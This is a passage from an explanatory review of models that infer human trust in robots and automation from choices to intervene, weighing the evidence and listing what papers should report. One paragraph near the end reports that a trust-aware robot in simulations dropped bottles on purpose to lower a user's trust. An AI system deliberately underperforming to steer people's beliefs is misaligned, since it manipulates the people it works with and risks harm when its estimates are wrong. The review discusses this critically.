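This assumes she gets the premium even if the batch spoils. If only good batches earned the premium, it would have to be 1.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.9.

The operator is indifferent at a premium of 0.5, so the calculation is missing something that favours manual control and is worth 1.0 to her. Three explanations would each account for the full 1.0. She may trust the controller less than she said and expect it to succeed only 75 per cent of the time; perhaps she repeated the figure in the manual instead of giving her own opinion. She may value being in control at 1.0. Or she may have been modest about her own skill and really expect to succeed 90 per cent of the time.

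Two further choices would help to separate these explanations. In the first, a lottery replaces the controller. The researcher draws a ball from a bag in which 85 of 100 balls win, and the operator has as much time for other work as the controller would have given her. She can see the odds, so distrust of the controller can't affect her decision. In the second, she chooses between the result of one of the controller's past batches and one of her own, both picked at random. Neither option gives her a batch to run, so she has no control or free time to gain or lose, and the expected premium for her own result is only 0.5.

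| What explains the missing 1.0 | Controller or manual | Lottery or manual | Controller's past result or her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| She really gives the controller a 75% chance | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Being in control is worth 1.0 to her | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| She really gives herself a 90% chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures show how much of her preference for manual control remains unexplained in each choice. A researcher with only the first column couldn't tell the explanations apart.

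Real results would be harder to interpret. If the researcher overestimated how much a participant valued free time, the results would look the same as if she liked being in control. To check, the researcher could repeat the original choice with no other work to do and a controller that takes no effort to use. A participant's pride can also persist after she gives up control, as it may have for some students in the soldier experiments. With a reward of 10, an error of only 5 percentage points in one stated belief shifts the remainder by 0.5, so the researcher needs precise estimates from each person.

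### Inferring trust from interventions

Engineers want robots to estimate people's trust during a task without asking them. The models for this usually treat trust as a hidden number. An update rule describes how the number changes when the robot succeeds or fails, and a choice rule gives the chance that a person with a certain level of trust will intervene. A computer can then find the levels of trust that would make the observed interventions likely.

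Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published one of these models, OPTIMo, in 2015. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in detail and reports a test on data from 21 people. They supervised a simulated drone that followed features such as a highway, a forest path and a coastline, and could take over the steering at any time.

OPTIMo represents trust as a number from 0 to 1 and updates its estimate every few seconds, with weights fitted to each person. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 in every three seconds of good performance. It dropped by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by 0.0089 in each further three seconds of failure. The choice rule for this participant, when trust was steady and nothing else called for an intervention, was

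chance of intervening = S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust)

where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), a curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of intervening is about 9 per cent when trust is 0.85 and more than 99 per cent when it is 0.80. If this person takes over, the model therefore assigns a much higher probability to levels of trust below 0.85. The full rule also includes recent changes in trust and outside causes, such as the person deciding to follow a different road. It has no term for workload or for the effort of taking over.

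Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the last five. Its predictions of people's trust ratings were off by about 0.16 (root mean square error). For a third of participants, predicted and actual ratings were significantly correlated, at .88 on average. With only five ratings per person, a correlation has to reach roughly .7 or .8 to be significant, so the average of the significant correlations was bound to be high. Because OPTIMo also used participants' reports during the sessions that their trust had gone up or down, the test doesn't show how well trust can be estimated from interventions alone.

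Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, based their choice rule on rewards. A robot cleared bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and people decided each time whether to let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team earned 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if it dropped it and got nothing if the person stepped in. In the model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, and for the glass

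chance of letting it continue = S(3 × believed chance of success − 9 × believed chance of failure)

Someone who gives the robot a 75 per cent chance lets it continue half the time, and someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance does so 86 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues compared the trust model with one in which people's beliefs about the robot never change. The trust model fitted the choices of 222 people better, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4 (higher is better). But it has at least three more adjustable parameters, and if we treat these scores as maximum likelihoods, the improvement would not be significant on a standard test that allows for the extra parameters.

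The more persuasive evidence came from having a robot use the model to decide what to move. It moved the bottles first, to build trust, and the glass last. In an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20, teams with this robot earned more than teams whose robot ignored trust and started with the glass, and participants intervened less. This shows that the order matters, but not necessarily because of trust. Someone who intervenes once at the start, out of curiosity, reduces the team's earnings less if the first object is a bottle. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team.

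### What happens when the choice rule leaves something out

Leaving workload out of the choice rule did little harm in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since participants had nothing else to do and lost no points by intervening. In most workplaces it would matter. Suppose the logarithm of the odds that a person leaves a robot alone is really

a + b × trust + c × load + d × cost of intervening

but the researcher's rule contains only a + b × trust. To reproduce the person's behaviour, the model's estimate has to absorb everything else:

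estimated trust = actual trust + (c × load + d × cost of intervening) ÷ b

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) provides realistic values for two of these weights. Eleven students supervised a grocery-collecting robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. The choice rule included trust in the robot and engagement in the ball task. The researchers estimated engagement from how well the students tracked the ball. When an obstacle blocked the robot's path, the weight was 0.20 for trust and 0.40 for engagement, so one extra point of engagement had the same effect as two extra points of trust.

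If a student's trust stays at 6 while her engagement rises from 7 to 8.5, then by this rule the chance that she lets the robot continue rises from 79 to 87 per cent. A model that omits engagement could fit this change only by raising its estimate of her trust from 6 to 9.

Mangalindan and Srivastava saw a difference of this kind between two experiments. The interruption rate was 17.3 per cent in their earlier study, which had no ball to track, and 9.5 per cent in the one with the ball, possibly because people had to divide their attention. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways. The researchers also suggest that engagement could itself measure trust, because people who distrust the robot watch it and neglect the ball. If so, including engagement in the rule removes some of the effect of trust along with the effect of load. The speed of the ball would be a safer measure of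 load, because the experimenters set it.

A wrong estimate of trust matters more when a robot acts on it. In simulations, Chen and colleagues' robot sometimes dropped bottles on purpose to lower the trust of someone who seemed too trusting, so that she would step in before it broke a glass. If she had left the robot alone only because she was busy, it would have dropped the bottles needlessly, and she might still have been too busy to save the glass.

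Adding workload to a model helps only if the model allows workload to affect the choice. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) estimated both trust and workload while people searched buildings with advice from a robot. To keep the model manageable, they assumed that trust alone determined whether people followed the advice, and that workload alone determined how long they took to answer. Under this assumption, someone who accepts advice because she is too busy to think about it counts as trusting. More data could not correct this, because the model does not allow workload to affect compliance.

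In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) model the choice as depending on trust, perceived risk and workload. Sixteen people drove a simulated car past construction zones and could turn its automation on and off. In the model, each driver has a personal threshold for each state, and she uses the automation if her trust or workload is above its threshold or her perceived risk is below its threshold. Manual driving is therefore more informative, because it implies fairly low trust, high perceived risk and low workload together, while automatic driving implies only that at least one of the three conditions for using the automation was met.

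Workload influenced only one driver's choice. The researchers point out that drivers had no second task, so their workload may never have been high enough to matter. The researchers also tested the model on the same drives they had fitted it to, which makes a good fit easier.

Jeevanandam and Jain's newer model, from *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), produces a range of possible values for each driver's trust, perceived risk and workload instead of a single best guess. It combines the record of when the automation was on with occasional ratings. In a test with 20 drivers, it predicted their use of the automation up to a minute ahead better than a standard probabilistic method did. Ranges make sense because several states of mind can lead to the same choice, although a range can also be right just because it is wide.

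None of these comparisons directly tests whether the hidden number is trust. A researcher could test this by suddenly giving people more work, or making it harder to intervene, while the robot performs exactly as before. If people's trust ratings stay level but the model's estimate of their trust rises, the model is also measuring something other than trust.

### What a paper should report

Kohn and colleagues want trust researchers to be clearer about what their measures capture. When a paper infers trust from choices, readers also need to know what else might have produced the choice. They could judge this better if every such paper reported:

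- the exact trust and self-confidence questions, and whether people answered them before or after choosing
- how well each person did by hand and with the machine, and what people knew about both
- how much practice people had in each mode, and which mode they used last before choosing
- the starting mode, and the time and effort needed to switch
- what people earned or lost in each mode, and what other work they had to do
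- how many people never switched, and how use varied between people
- when people switched, relative to faults, repairs and changes in workload
- how closely people monitored the machine in each mode
- the separate effects of trust and self-confidence, both between people and within the same person over time
- for a model that infers trust, the full choice rule and how well it predicts new data compared with a model that leaves trust out
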